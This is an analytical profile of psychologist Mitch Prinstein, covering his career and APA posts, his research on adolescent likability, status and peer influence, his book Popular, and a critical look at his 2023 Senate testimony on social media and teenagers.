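# Mitch Prinstein: career, research on adolescent popularity, and work on social media and AI

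## Training, university posts and roles at the American Psychological Association

Mitchell J. Prinstein is a clinical psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) who studies how teenagers get on with one another and how that affects their mental health. He wrote *Popular*, a book for general readers on why popularity matters. He testified before the US Senate on social media in 2023 and on AI chatbots in 2025. From 2021 until November 2024 he was chief science officer of the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States, and he now advises it on science.

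People ask Prinstein about artificial intelligence partly because of his research on teenage popularity. He was studying friendship, rejection and imitation among classmates years before teenagers carried smartphones. Much of this social life then moved onto social media, and some young people now look to chatbots for company they might once have sought from each other. People also ask him because, from 2021, his job was to bring psychological research to governments, companies and courts.

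### Training and university posts

Mitch Prinstein is a clinical psychologist, trained to assess and treat mental disorders, who also does research. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he earned a bachelor's degree at Emory University in Atlanta in 1992, then a master's (1994) and a doctorate (1997) at the University of Miami, where he trained in clinical work with children. He completed his clinical internship, a year of supervised practice, at Brown University in Rhode Island. He stayed at Brown's medical school until 1999 on a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main federal funder of research on mental illness.

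Yale hired Prinstein as an assistant professor in 1999, and from 2001 he directed its training of clinical psychologists. He moved to UNC as an associate professor in 2004 and has been on its faculty since. He ran the clinical psychology programme there from 2006 to 2018, became a full professor in 2008, and has held the John Van Seters Distinguished Professorship since 2014. He also served for shorter periods, up to 2021, as director of graduate studies and as assistant dean of UNC's honours college.

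The letters ABPP after Prinstein's name refer to the American Board of Professional Psychology, which certified him in clinical child and adolescent psychology in 2012. Board certification is voluntary, unlike the state licence a psychologist needs to treat patients independently. A board of specialists examines the candidate's competence in one area of practice.

Prinstein studies peer relations, or how children and adolescents treat others their own age: whom they like, whom they shut out or bully, who their friends are and whose behaviour they copy. He is particularly interested in how these experiences are linked to depression, self-injury and suicidal behaviour. His first large grant, from NIMH (2000–2006, $1.7 million), dealt with peer functioning and suicidality at the transition to adolescence. Another (2009–2014, $2.5 million), held with the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, was for research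 on how peers influence behaviour that endangers health. Three more, all with the suicide researcher Matthew Nock, funded a search for predictors of suicidal behaviour in adolescent girls. The sixth, which began in 2020, was about why some adolescents' brains make them more susceptible to peer influence and drug use. The six grants total about $18.5 million, and Prinstein shared all but the first with other lead investigators.

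### The Winston Center

None of those six titles mentions technology. Most of the money for research on technology came from a private source, the Winston Family Foundation. UNC-Chapel Hill dates the partnership to 2018, when the foundation and the university started an initiative on technology and adolescent brain development, called "WiFi" for short. The first Winston grant that Prinstein lists ran from 2020 to 2022 and was worth just over $3 million. It is presumably the one the foundation calls its three-year planning grant.

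The full centre followed in March 2022. UNC-Chapel Hill announced in *Studying technology and teen mental health* (2022) that the foundation had given $10 million for a Winston National Center on Technology Use, Brain and Psychological Development, to study the long-term effects of technology and social media on teenagers' social and emotional development. It is now called the Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development and is part of the university's College of Arts and Sciences. Prinstein is its co-director, and he held the founding grant jointly with Eva Telzer, a UNC psychologist who studies the adolescent brain. The centre treats the foundation's gift as seed funding and invites other individuals, foundations and corporations to give.

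The Winston grants on Prinstein's CV, including a small supplement in 2021, total about $13.6 million, nearly three-quarters of what the six federal grants brought in over two decades. UNC-Chapel Hill attributes the original initiative to James Winston Jr., a director of the foundation who had worked for decades in the field of addiction and was alarmed by the association he saw between heavier device use and addiction. His concern predates the centre, but that doesn't make its findings wrong, and the Winston Center defines its subject as both the positive and the detrimental uses of technology. Prinstein has also worked with technology companies, and his *Bio and CV* lists Google and Apple among the organisations he has advised.

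### The APA, from student leader to chief science officer

The APA was founded in 1892 and has more than 190,000 members, including researchers, teachers, therapists, consultants and students. It is both a scientific body, which publishes journals and issues statements on what the research shows, and a professional association, which accredits training programmes and lobbies governments on matters such as licensing and what insurers pay psychologists. Much of the lobbying goes through a companion organisation, APA Services, which has a different tax status. Members' dues came to $8.7 million in 2024, of which $4.9 million went to APA Services, according to APA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2024). Dues made up about 7% of revenues of roughly $130 million.

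When an APA officer tells a Senate committee what psychologists know, he represents both a body of knowledge and an organisation that looks after the interests of practising psychologists. These two roles have long conflicted. In 1988 a group of researchers and scientifically minded practitioners founded a separate society, now the Association for Psychological Science, because they thought the APA had come to serve therapists at the expense of research. Prinstein is a fellow of both. The APA now also has ties to AI companies. In late 2026 a banner on its *Editorial Fellow* web page listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of an APA Center for Behavioral Science and AI. Prinstein's biography mentions no role in that center.

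Prinstein first became involved in the association through student governance. From 1996 to 1999, while finishing his doctorate and starting at Brown, he chaired the American Psychological Association of Graduate Students, which represents the APA's student members. He was then the first person to represent that group on the APA's board of directors, though he was no longer a student by then. His CV dates the board seat to 2000–2001, when he was already teaching at Yale. From 2001 to 2004 he chaired a committee for psychologists early in their careers.

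Prinstein has edited three editions of *The Portable Mentor*, a handbook on making a career in psychology, and co-wrote a guide to applying for clinical internships.

He next worked on how the APA governs itself. Between 2011 and 2014 he sat on its Good Governance Group and then on the group that carried out the reforms. Under the reforms, the Council of Representatives, the large assembly that sets APA policy, handed most of its power over finances to the much smaller board. Until 2017 the Council alone chose the board. That year the whole membership, then about 115,700 people, could vote, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dr. Mitch Prinstein Elected to APA Board of Directors* (2017). They elected Prinstein to a three-year term, beginning in January 2018, in a seat meant for science and academia.

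The APA named him chief science officer, a staff position, in January 2021, almost as soon as that term ended. He began moving into the post on 1 March and took it up full-time on 1 July, on leave from UNC but still on its faculty, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *APA Names Dr. Mitch Prinstein Chief Science Officer* (2021). He also stepped back from co-leading two of his federal grants to make time for the job.

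The science officer leads the association's science agenda and argues for the use of psychological research in universities, government, industry and the law. In these years the advocacy took Prinstein to Washington, where he represented psychology before the White House science office, the Federal Trade Commission and the Surgeon General's office, among others. By April 2024 his CV also listed testimony to two Senate committees. His own statement on taking the job emphasized research. In *Meet APA's New Science Officer*, an announcement by the Association for Behavioral and Cognitive Therapies, he called science "the heart of our field".

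### The reorganisation of November 2024

Prinstein left his post as the APA's chief science officer in November 2024, when the association rearranged its senior staff. Many biographies still describe him as holding that post.

Until then, practice, education and science had each been a separate directorate. The APA combined all three with applied psychology (the use of psychological research in places such as workplaces and courts) in a single unit. It eliminated three posts on its executive leadership team, but Prinstein stayed, with a new job coordinating the four areas. The APA said it made the change because its departments worked too much in isolation, and that the work of its advocacy and communications staff had improved after similar mergers. When members of the Council asked whether the real motive was to save money, the APA replied that administrative costs would fall but that better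 collaboration was the major benefit. According to the same document, the APA was under some financial strain, with an 8% cut in most areas of spending that year and trouble expected in publishing and in the Washington property market, where it owns two office buildings.

The ranking of the areas seems to have bothered members more. Council members asked whether practice and education now came under science. The APA said they did not, calling the four areas "co-equals" and adding, "Science does not sit above the others." The organisation chart supports this, as science got its own head, Adrienne Stith Butler, on the same level as Lynn Bufka for practice, Sue Orsillo for education and Dennis Stolle for applied psychology. All staff below the executive level kept their jobs, and the APA said it had cut no programmes.

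Still, the worry was understandable. Three executives had lost their posts, and the chief science officer was now responsible for coordinating all four areas. The director of the accreditation office, which deals with the training of practitioners, now reported to him. Even if the four areas were equal, their coordinator came from one of them. The APA seems to have been aware of this, because its answer on Prinstein's role emphasizes his credentials as a practitioner and teacher: his board certification, licences in three states, and experience in treating suicidal young people. All of this comes from a document that the APA's senior staff wrote in consultation with the board, so it presents the members' side of the argument only as questions.

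They also complained about procedure, because nobody had raised the plan at the Council's meeting in August 2024. The APA explained that the plan did not yet exist then. The board heard about the proposed structure three times from early October, but without the names of the people who would lose their jobs. The chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr., had authority over staffing decisions. The APA defended that division of powers but promised to talk to the Council more openly about such pressures in future.

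Prinstein's new title was "Chief of Psychology Strategy and Integration", which he usually shortens to chief of psychology. The full title appears in *Distinguished Career Contributions to Science Award Winner*, a notice of a 2025 career award from the Society of Clinical Child and Adolescent Psychology, an APA division of which he had once been president.

That job has also ended. By 2026 Prinstein was describing both APA posts in the past tense and giving his current role as senior science advisor. Children and Screens, a non-profit that works on children and digital media, lists the same role in its profile, *Mitch Prinstein, PhD, ABPP*. Neither biography gives a date or reason for the change, but it must have come after the award notice, which still lists him as chief.

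Some pages from institutions with close ties to Prinstein are out of date. The University of Miami's *Inaugural Recipient*, on a page with a 2026 copyright line, still lists him as chief science officer. The Winston Center's *Mitch Prinstein, Ph.D* gives his new title, chief of psychology, but a few lines later describes the chief science officer's duties as his current work. He was chief science officer when he testified to the Senate about social media in 2023, and chief of psychology when he returned in 2025 to testify about chatbots.

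## Likability, status and peer influence: the research and the book Popular

Years before either Senate hearing, Prinstein was studying popularity using a method called peer nomination. Each pupil gets a list of everyone in the year group and marks the names that fit a description, such as the people they most like to spend time with. Researchers then count how often each name is marked. Many psychologists consider this the most reliable way to measure a pupil's standing, because the counts come from the peers whose opinions determine it.

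Researchers measure likability and status with different questions, which give different rankings. Likability is how much a young person's peers like them, calculated from how many peers name them as "liked most" and how many as "liked least". Status is how popular, visible and influential peers say a young person is, whether or not they like that person. To measure it, researchers ask pupils who is most and least popular. Journal articles usually call likability "social preference" and status "peer-perceived popularity".

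In an invented class of 20, nine classmates name pupil A among those they like most, and one names A among those they like least. For pupil B, the counts are four and eight. The class average is four on both questions, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2.5 for "liked most" and 2 for "liked least". Subtracting the average from each count and dividing by that question's standard deviation puts the two counts on the same scale. Likability is the "liked most" score minus the "liked least" score.

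| Pupil | Liked most | Liked least | Likability | Classmates who call the pupil popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9 − 4) / 2.5 = 2 | (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | (4 − 4) / 2.5 = 0 | (8 − 4) / 2 = 2 | −2 | 12 |

The class likes A far better, but B has the status. (Published studies also subtract the "least popular" votes and rescale the final scores.)

The likability score doesn't distinguish pupils who divide the class from ordinary ones. A pupil with nine "liked most" votes and eight "liked least" votes would score 2 − 2 = 0, the same as a pupil with four of each. Psychologists call pupils who divide the class "controversial", and these pupils often have high status.

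### Aggression and high status

For *Forms and Functions of Adolescent Peer Aggression*, Prinstein and Cillessen (2003) collected nominations from 235 tenth-graders, mostly aged 16, at a suburban high school in New England. Likability and status correlated at 0.68, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. So most pupils who were high on one were fairly high on the other, and someone like B is an exception. The correlation was stronger among boys (0.80) than among girls (0.57).

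Prinstein and his co-author, the psychologist Antonius Cillessen, were interested in an apparent contradiction in earlier research. Decades of studies had found that peers reject aggressive children, but newer studies repeatedly found aggressive children who were popular. Prinstein and Cillessen suspected that the studies were measuring different things. They asked 26 pupils, whom teachers had picked as good observers of the social scene, to name classmates who used three forms of aggression: overt (hitting, threats, name-calling), relational (using a friendship to hurt someone, for instance by giving them the silent treatment) and reputational (spreading rumours to damage someone's standing).

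The three forms of aggression together accounted for 32% of the variation in status but only 4% of the variation in likability. Pupils known for reputational aggression tended to have high status, as did those known for relational aggression, though less strongly. Overtly aggressive pupils tended to be less liked. Victims of rumours also tended to have high status, which Prinstein and Cillessen took as a sign that pupils attack rivals close to their own rank. Pupils who used aggression to get what they wanted tended to have high status, whereas those who were aggressive because they were hurt or angry scored lower on both status and likability. Aggression was also somewhat higher among pupils with the very lowest status, so its relationship with status forms a J-shaped curve.

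The 4% figure means that aggressive pupils were not, on the whole, much less liked than others. The strong negative link between aggression and likability appears when comparing equally popular pupils, among whom the more aggressive are usually less liked.

Seventeen months later, Prinstein and Cillessen surveyed 159 of the same pupils. Those who had started with high status and low likability had become more relationally and reputationally aggressive than their earlier behaviour would predict. For overt aggression, this was true only of girls. Aggressive pupils did not gain status. Prinstein and Cillessen suggest that aggression helps pupils keep status rather than win it. That may be right, but status hardly changed in those 17 months (the two measurements correlated at 0.89), so there was little change for aggression to explain. All of these measures also reflect reputation at one school,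 and pupils may notice a popular classmate's gossip more than anyone else's.

### Influence or choice of friends

If high-status pupils are often aggressive, it matters whether others copy them. Teenagers drink about as much as their friends do and hold similar attitudes, but this resemblance has at least two sources. In *Beyond Homophily*, a review of a decade of research, Brechwald and Prinstein (2011) separate selection, in which teenagers choose friends who are already like them, from socialisation, in which friends grow more alike over time. Only socialisation is peer influence in the sense of peers causing a change. Friends also share a school and often a neighbourhood, and something there may be changing them both.

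Researchers can't distinguish between these with a survey that measures everyone only once. Asking teenagers what their friends do adds to the problem, because teenagers' behaviour matches their beliefs about their peers more closely than it matches what those peers report about themselves. A heavy drinker, for example, may assume that everyone else drinks heavily.

Brechwald and Prinstein describe several reasons a teenager might conform. Copying popular classmates may bring some of their status, and friends may reward the behaviour directly. Fitting in with a valued group can also be satisfying in itself, because it supports the teenager's sense of who they are. The review cites evidence that peers influence academic motivation and helpfulness as well as smoking, aggression and self-injury, and treats peer influence as a normal part of growing up.

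### The chat-room experiment

Researchers can cleanly rule out selection by choosing the peers themselves. Cohen and Prinstein (2006) did this with a simulated internet chat room in *Peer Contagion of Aggression and Health Risk Behavior Among Adolescent Males*. Their participants were 43 white boys aged 16 and 17, all of average likability and status, from a high school where the researchers had already collected nominations from 273 pupils.

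Each boy believed he was chatting with three boys from his year at computers elsewhere in the building, though in fact a program generated all three. He never learned their names, but he could see the first names and last initials of each one's three best friends, who were real pupils at the school. Cohen and Prinstein randomly assigned the boys to two groups. The listed friends were high in the school's hierarchy for one group and low for the other. The supposed peers' hobbies reinforced the impression, with parties and sport for the high-status peers and reading and computers for the low-status ones.

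The boys then answered questions about what they would do in awkward situations, such as being offered a marijuana cigarette at a concert. Each boy answered after the three fake peers, who on most questions chose something clearly more aggressive or risky than the average boy at the school would choose. The peers' answers were the same in both groups, and only their apparent status differed. Afterwards each boy "logged off" and answered the same questions in private.

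Boys with high-status peers gave riskier answers than boys with low-status peers. The gap was 0.73 standard deviations in public, which is medium to large by the usual conventions, and 0.69 in private. The gap barely shrank when nobody was watching, which suggests that the boys weren't only showing off and had, at least for the moment, taken on the attitudes.

Finally, the group could vote someone out of the chat room. One of the fake peers had given "uncool" answers, and the other two voted against him, leaving the participant with the deciding vote. In the high-status group, 86% voted to exclude him, compared with 52% in the low-status group. The vote was the experiment's only measure of actual behaviour. With about 21 boys in each group, the difference was seven or eight boys.

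Part of the gap came from boys moving away from low-status peers. When those peers gave risky answers, boys responded more cautiously than they did on questions where the peers gave ordinary ones. The 0.73 therefore combines boys' movement toward popular peers' answers with their movement away from low-status peers' answers, and is not the effect of popular peers compared with having no peers present. Socially anxious boys, however, also went along with low-status peers in public. A boy's history of aggression or drug use made no detectable difference to how much he conformed.

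Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than any survey of friends. But the experiment covered only one session with white boys from one school, and Cohen and Prinstein couldn't follow the effects over time because they had to reveal the deception afterwards. The high-status peers also had friends who were both liked and popular, so the experiment can't separate the effects of likability and status. *Relative likeability and relative popularity as sources of influence in children's friendships* gives some reason to doubt that status alone was responsible. In this longitudinal study of teenagers' attitudes to immigrants, well-liked pupils influenced their friends more, while popularity made no difference.

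### Depression and self-injury among friends

Researchers cannot ethically try to make teenagers depressed in a chat room, so the best available evidence on whether peers influence depression comes from longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly. *Friendship Context Matters* (Giletta, Scholte and colleagues, 2012), which Prinstein co-authored, surveyed 704 Italian pupils twice, six months apart. The pupils named their friends in order of closeness and answered questions about heavy drinking and symptoms of depression.

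The researchers first fitted a statistical model to the whole friendship network. The model estimates changes in friendship and behaviour together, to separate pupils' choice of similar friends from the influence of those friends. Pupils chose friends who drank as much as they did, and their drinking then became more like their friends'. Pupils with similar depressive symptoms also befriended each other, but across the network their symptoms did not converge.

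They then looked at pairs of friends. Among girls who named each other as very best friend both times, the correlation between the two girls' symptoms rose from 0.07 to 0.35. Boys showed no similar rise. Giletta and colleagues think that close friends who talk at length about their problems may worsen each other's symptoms, and that girls talk this way more than boys do, but they did not measure the conversations.

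This is weak evidence that depression spreads. The p-value was 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and the comparison was one of ten. Very few pairs were stable very best friends. A shared misfortune, such as a falling-out with the rest of their group, could also have moved both girls' symptoms in the same direction. But three earlier network studies found depression spreading among friends, so whether there was a wider effect in Italy isn't settled either.

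The findings on self-injury are more consistent. Prinstein, Heilbron and colleagues (2010), in *Peer influence and nonsuicidal self injury*, followed 377 adolescents from the community for a year and 140 psychiatric inpatients for 18 months. In both groups, girls whose friends injured themselves were more likely to do so later, even after the researchers controlled for depression. They found no such effect for boys. The inpatient data are based on patients' perceptions of their friends. Both influence and selection seemed to operate in this group, since patients who injured themselves increasingly saw their friends as depressed or self-injuring too. *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior*, a meta-analysis of studies that separate influence from selection, describes the evidence on sex differences in susceptibility as inconsistent, so the self-injury findings don't establish that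 girls are more impressionable in general.

### The argument of *Popular*

In 2017 Prinstein took the distinction between likability and status to general readers. The American edition of *Popular* had the subtitle *The Power of Likability in a Status-Obsessed World*. The British one was bolder: *Why Being Liked is the Secret to Greater Success and Happiness*. The argument runs roughly like this:

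1. There are two kinds of popularity, likability and status.
2. Adolescence sharpens the wish for status.
3. Likable people go on to have better adult lives.
4. People who pursue status go on to have worse ones.
5. So people should cultivate likability.

The nomination studies support the distinction between likability and status, although the two usually go together. According to the publisher, Penguin Random House, Prinstein argues in *Popular* that teenagers suddenly begin to care about "status, power, influence, and notoriety". He attributes this partly to changes in the brain around puberty, and later applied the same explanation to social media.

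Reviewers liked the book and were struck mostly by its distinction between likability and status. PopMatters summed it up as two kinds of popularity, one of them good. *Library Journal* gave the book a starred review and strongly recommended it to public libraries. Kirkus Reviews (2017) called it "repetitive" but "eye-opening".

Some reviewers also noticed a tension between the book's account of popularity's early roots and its advice. According to Kirkus Reviews, Prinstein argues that the course of a person's popularity is set as early as first grade, yet he ends with qualities that anyone can cultivate, such as taking turns in conversation. Dexter, reviewing the book for the website Shiny New Books, thought the idea that popularity has its roots in the teenage years could be devastating for less popular readers, but found the book positive overall because of its advice. Kirkus also describes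 status as the highly variable kind of popularity, but at the New England school Prinstein studied, status was more stable than likability over 17 months, with correlations over time of 0.89 and 0.69 respectively.

### Do well-liked children have better adult lives?

Several long-term studies support this claim. In *Long-Term Follow-Up of Early Detected Vulnerable Children*, Emory Cowen and colleagues (1973) asked American third-graders to cast their classmates in the good and bad roles of an imaginary play. More than a decade later, they checked a local register of psychiatric patients. The children's casting choices predicted who would be on it better than teachers' ratings or test scores did.

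In *Peer Status in School and Adult Disease Risk*, Ylva Almquist (2009) used a survey in which more than 14,000 Stockholm children born in 1953 named the classmates they most liked to work with. Children whom few classmates had chosen had higher rates of several kinds of illness in hospital records over the next three decades. In *Popularity*, Gabriella Conti and colleagues (2013) studied men who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. They estimated that moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in friendship nominations was associated with wages about 10% higher nearly 40 years later.

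A link that lasts so long is unlikely to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. Jeffrey Parker and Steven Asher set out the problem in *Peer Relations and Later Personal Adjustment* (1987). Rejection may do lasting damage, for instance because a child whom nobody plays with gets less practice at getting on with people. Or it may be an early sign of something else, such as a difficult temperament or the beginnings of a mental illness, that would have caused trouble in adulthood anyway. Researchers can adjust for family background and ability, but not for everything that makes a child hard to like.

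Another problem, specific to *Popular*, is that the Stockholm and Wisconsin studies counted how many classmates chose a child but did not measure status separately. Because likability and status overlap so much, status could explain some of the later advantage. To show that likability is the kind of popularity that matters, a study has to measure both and follow people into adulthood.

However, some evidence suggests that close friendships may matter more for later mental health than being widely liked. Rachel Narr and colleagues (2019), in *Close Friendship Strength and Broader Peer Group Desirability as Differential Predictors of Adult Mental Health*, followed 169 teenagers from age 15 to 25. Those with strong close friendships became less depressed and less anxious. Those whom many peers wanted to spend time with, which is close to Prinstein's idea of likability, became more socially anxious.

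Prinstein has since gone further than the book, saying that peer relations predict adult outcomes better than IQ or family income. Cowen's study supports a narrower claim, that peer relations predict psychiatric treatment better than test scores do, but the general claim is too strong. The Wisconsin result shows that friendship nominations still predict wages after allowing for other factors, not that they predict wages better than those factors do. A fair comparison would measure all three predictors equally well in the same children, and the best predictor might well differ between depression, heart disease and pay. The distinction matters because Prinstein's case against companion chatbots relies on the long-term importance of learning to get on with peers, but doesn't require peer relations to predict outcomes better than IQ does.

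### Does pursuing status do harm?

The evidence here is weaker, partly because "pursuing status" can mean several things. A teenager may have status without seeking it, or crave it and never get it. The New England study measured status that pupils already had and linked it to more aggression 17 months later, when they were still in high school.

Joseph Allen and colleagues came closer in *What Ever Happened to the "Cool" Kids?* (2014), which followed 184 young people from age 13 to 23. Some of the 13-year-olds were trying to seem older through minor delinquency, early romances and a preference for good-looking friends. They tended to be popular at first, but their popularity faded, and by their early twenties they had more trouble with alcohol, drugs and the law, and more difficulty in close relationships. This fits Prinstein's argument well. But the study measured precocious behaviour,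 and a 13-year-old who steals and drinks may have problems later for reasons that have little to do with wanting status. Someone who seeks status by captaining a team or running for class president might fare quite differently.

The advice to cultivate likability depends on people being able to change how much others like them. Sherri Oden and Steven Asher tested this in *Coaching Children in Social Skills for Friendship Making* (1977). They coached unpopular children in skills such as taking turns and paying attention to a playmate, and classmates became keener to play with them. This is encouraging for children's play, but it leaves open whether such coaching improves health or earnings at 40. Teenagers may also have less freedom to ignore status than the advice assumes. *Pressured to climb the social ladder*, a study of aggression and popularity, starts from the observation that parents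 and friends help shape adolescents' social goals, and that some adolescents feel pressure from them to be popular.

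## Social media as a new setting for peer relations: the studies and the 2023 Senate testimony

Prinstein's early studies took place in schools, at a time when classmates had little contact after they went home. He later studied how peer relations change once teenagers carry phones, working with Jacqueline Nesi and Sophia Choukas-Bradley, two psychologists who trained with him at UNC. In *Transformation of Adolescent Peer Relations in the Social Media Context* (2018), the three argue that social media changes the experience of gossiping, flirting and competing. Many researchers had assumed that teenagers simply do these things online as they always have in person.

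Their theory starts from a list of features of social media. Prinstein (2023) gave eight of them in slides for a short talk, and four matter most here. Social media is public, so a remark can reach hundreds of people. It is permanent, or at least anyone can save a copy. It is available at any hour, and apps put a number on approval. The other four features are delay between messages, missing cues such as tone of voice, an emphasis on pictures, and algorithms that choose what each user sees.

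Countability is the feature of social media most closely connected to Prinstein's older research. He kept pupils' likability and status scores confidential, whereas Instagram shows a like count under the photo. That count is a poor measure of either quality, since it depends on how many followers someone has and how freely they like other people's posts. But teenagers can watch it change and compare it with a friend's.

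*Somebody’s Gonna Go Home and Put it on Facebook*, a study of exposure to violence online, summarises five ways these features can alter an experience. They can make it more frequent or immediate, as when a rumour gets round the school by evening. They can also make it more intense, or different in kind, like a quarrel in which nobody sees the other's face. Social media also lets teenagers make up for something they lack offline (a shy pupil may find friends in a fan group), and it creates experiences with no real offline equivalent.

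Social media can help or harm teenagers' relationships. Its constant availability can keep a quarrel going at midnight, but it also lets a lonely teenager reach a friend. *Young Sexual Minority Adolescent Experiences of Self-expression and Isolation on Social Media* says that peer influence may spread faster and further online. It cites evidence that teenagers who see more of their friends posting about alcohol are more likely to post about it themselves. But drinkers also choose friends who drink, so this evidence, like the older friendship surveys, does not separate peer influence from choice of friends.

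### Seeking likes

Nesi and Prinstein studied online status seeking in *In Search of Likes* (2019). They surveyed 716 high-school pupils aged about 16, then surveyed them again a year later. Pupils nominated peers who put a lot of effort into getting likes and comments. Those with this reputation reported more substance use and risky sexual behaviour a year later. According to *Focus on Self-Presentation on Social Media across Sociodemographic Variables, Lifestyles, and Personalities*, Nesi and Prinstein's explanation is that these teenagers try to raise their status by taking offline risks that their peers consider popular.

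This finding fits the argument of *Popular* better than some of the evidence in the book's favour, because it is about seeking status rather than having it. It still doesn't show that chasing likes leads to drinking. A teenager who badly wants status might do both, and classmates may be quicker to notice someone chasing likes if that person is often at parties.

### The brain-scan study

Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media With Longitudinal Functional Brain Development*, looked for changes in the brain. The team included Prinstein and Eva Telzer, his co-director at the Winston Center. They recruited 178 pupils from three middle schools in rural North Carolina and analysed data from 169, who were nearly 13 on average. They planned to scan each pupil once a year for three years with functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from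 changes in blood flow. About two-thirds completed all three scans.

At the first visit the pupils estimated how many times a day they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. In the scanner they played a game. They saw a cue indicating whether they were playing to see a happy face or to avoid an angry one, and then had to press a button quickly. The researchers measured the brain's response to the cue, while the pupils were anticipating the face.

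Fifty-six pupils checked the apps more than 15 times a day in total, and 79 checked each app less than once a day. At 12, the frequent checkers had weaker responses than the infrequent checkers in several brain regions involved in reward, emotion and self-control. Over the following years, the frequent checkers' responses grew stronger, while the infrequent checkers' responses grew weaker. In a cluster covering parts of the left amygdala, insula and ventral striatum, the coefficients for change with age were 0.11 for frequent checkers and −0.12 for infrequent checkers.

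The groups already differed at the first scan, so the study can't show whether checking had changed the pupils' brains or existing differences had led some pupils to check more, as Maza and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked about checking only once, showed the pupils photographs of strangers' faces in the scanner rather than comments from friends, and didn't test whether the frequent checkers became unhappier. The Winston Center's summary for general readers is titled *The brains of teens who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive*. In it, the centre calls the change "not necessarily good or bad", since it might help teenagers get by in a digital world.

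### The testimony of 14 February 2023

Six weeks after that study appeared, Prinstein testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee as the only scientist on the panel. The hearing record, *Protecting Our Children Online* (2023), shows that much of the session was about sexual exploitation and the companies' immunity from lawsuits. One witness had lost her son to suicide after bullying on anonymous apps.

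Prinstein began by arguing that young people crave attention and praise from their peers from about the age of 10, but that the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, doesn't finish developing until 25. His written statement describes adolescents as "all gas pedal with no brakes". In his spoken testimony he softened this to "weak brakes", and later that year he told a reporter, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the brakes were "relatively low-functioning". But under questioning at the hearing, he made the stronger claim that young people were "biologically incapable of stopping themselves" from using the platforms incessantly. This is an overstatement, because nearly half the pupils in his own team's brain study didn't check any of the three apps daily, though some of them may not have had accounts.

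Prinstein argued that platform features exploit this weakness. Likes and reposts supply the attention that teenagers crave, and an algorithm lines up another video before they have decided to stop. Follower counts direct them towards numbers instead of friendships, which he called "the empty calories of social interaction". He listed harms including symptoms of dependency, stress from notifications, exposure to hateful content, and lost sleep. He also told senators that frequent technology use "may change adolescent brain growth" and teenagers' self-control. The caution is warranted because the Maza study measured activity in a brain region used for self-control, not how well the pupils controlled themselves.

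Prinstein therefore wanted Congress to outlaw the use of children's data, curb psychological tactics that create addiction or covertly influence children, and make companies disclose what they know about the risks of their products. He also asked for warnings on harmful content, better education for families and much more money for research, saying that $15 million would "not move the needle". When the committee's chair, Richard Durbin, asked what kind of help children needed, Prinstein suggested reminders that they had been online longer than they intended, and age-based controls on features that feed the craving for attention.

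Prinstein testified that the average teenager picks up the phone more than 100 times a day and spends over eight hours online (8.2 in the written version), "mostly on social media". These figures can't have come from the Maza study, which recorded neither pickups nor hours. Eight hours of screen time is plausible, since Common Sense Media, a non-profit that surveys children's media use, reported 8 hours 39 minutes a day for American teenagers in 2021, excluding schoolwork. But social media took up only about an hour and a half of that, and most of the rest was television, videos and games. Gallup's 2023 figure for social media was much higher, at 4.8 hours, which shows how much the estimate depends on the questions asked and on what counts as social media.

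Prinstein also qualified these numbers in his written statement. He wrote that researchers lacked causal data on many of the issues, that screen time alone was probably not harmful, and that online friendships could help young people. He told the committee that online activity "likely offers both benefits and harms". If screen time alone does little harm, the main concern about eight hours a day is what teenagers see in that time and what they miss, particularly sleep.

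### What likes do to the brain

In his written testimony, Prinstein claimed that likes on dangerous images reduce activity in the part of the adolescent brain that inhibits behaviour. If correct, this would connect the parts of his argument. However, *What the brain 'Likes'* (Sherman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2018), the paper he cited, examines what happens when people give likes to others. In the study, 58 adolescents and young adults viewed photos in a scanner during a task that imitated social media. Giving a like activated regions involved in reward and in executive function, the mental control of one's own actions.

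He probably had an earlier experiment in mind. In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, Sherman, Payton and colleagues (2016) showed 34 teenagers 148 photos that had supposedly been posted on Instagram. Some were neutral and others showed risky behaviour such as drinking or smoking. The researchers set the like counts themselves. Half the teenagers saw a given photo with many likes and half saw it with few, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Media ‘Likes’ Impact Teens’ Brains and Behavior*.

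The teenagers were more likely to like a photo that already had many likes, whether it was neutral or risky. Separately, activity in the brain's cognitive-control network fell when they looked at risky photos. But that drop comes from comparing risky photos with neutral ones, not photos with many likes with photos with few. The testimony attributes to the likes a difference that Sherman and colleagues found between kinds of picture. (College students showed no such drop when they viewed risky photos, which does fit the idea that self-control matures late.)

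The experiment supports a more modest claim, that teenagers are more likely to approve of a picture of someone smoking if strangers seem to have approved of it first. This resembles the boys' conformity in the chat room. Because the researchers controlled the likes, the experiment is evidence that likes affected the teenagers' approval, but it measured that approval only by button presses in a scanner.

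### Objections to the brain account

It is hard to infer what someone wants from which parts of their brain are active. Activity in the striatum, which researchers often call a reward region, is consistent with craving but doesn't measure it. The striatum responds to both pleasant and unpleasant social feedback, according to *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity*, a systematic review. Receiving a like also activates areas that handle vision and movement.

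This research also contains little that is specific to social media. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* links young people's sensitivity to likes to the size of certain brain regions, and suggests that similar mechanisms process feedback online and face to face. This supports Prinstein's premise that teenagers bring an existing sensitivity to feedback with them when they go online, but it gives no reason to think that likes are worse for them than approval in person. To argue that, Prinstein needs the theory he developed with Nesi and Choukas-Bradley, which holds that online feedback differs in how many people respond, how publicly, and how often.

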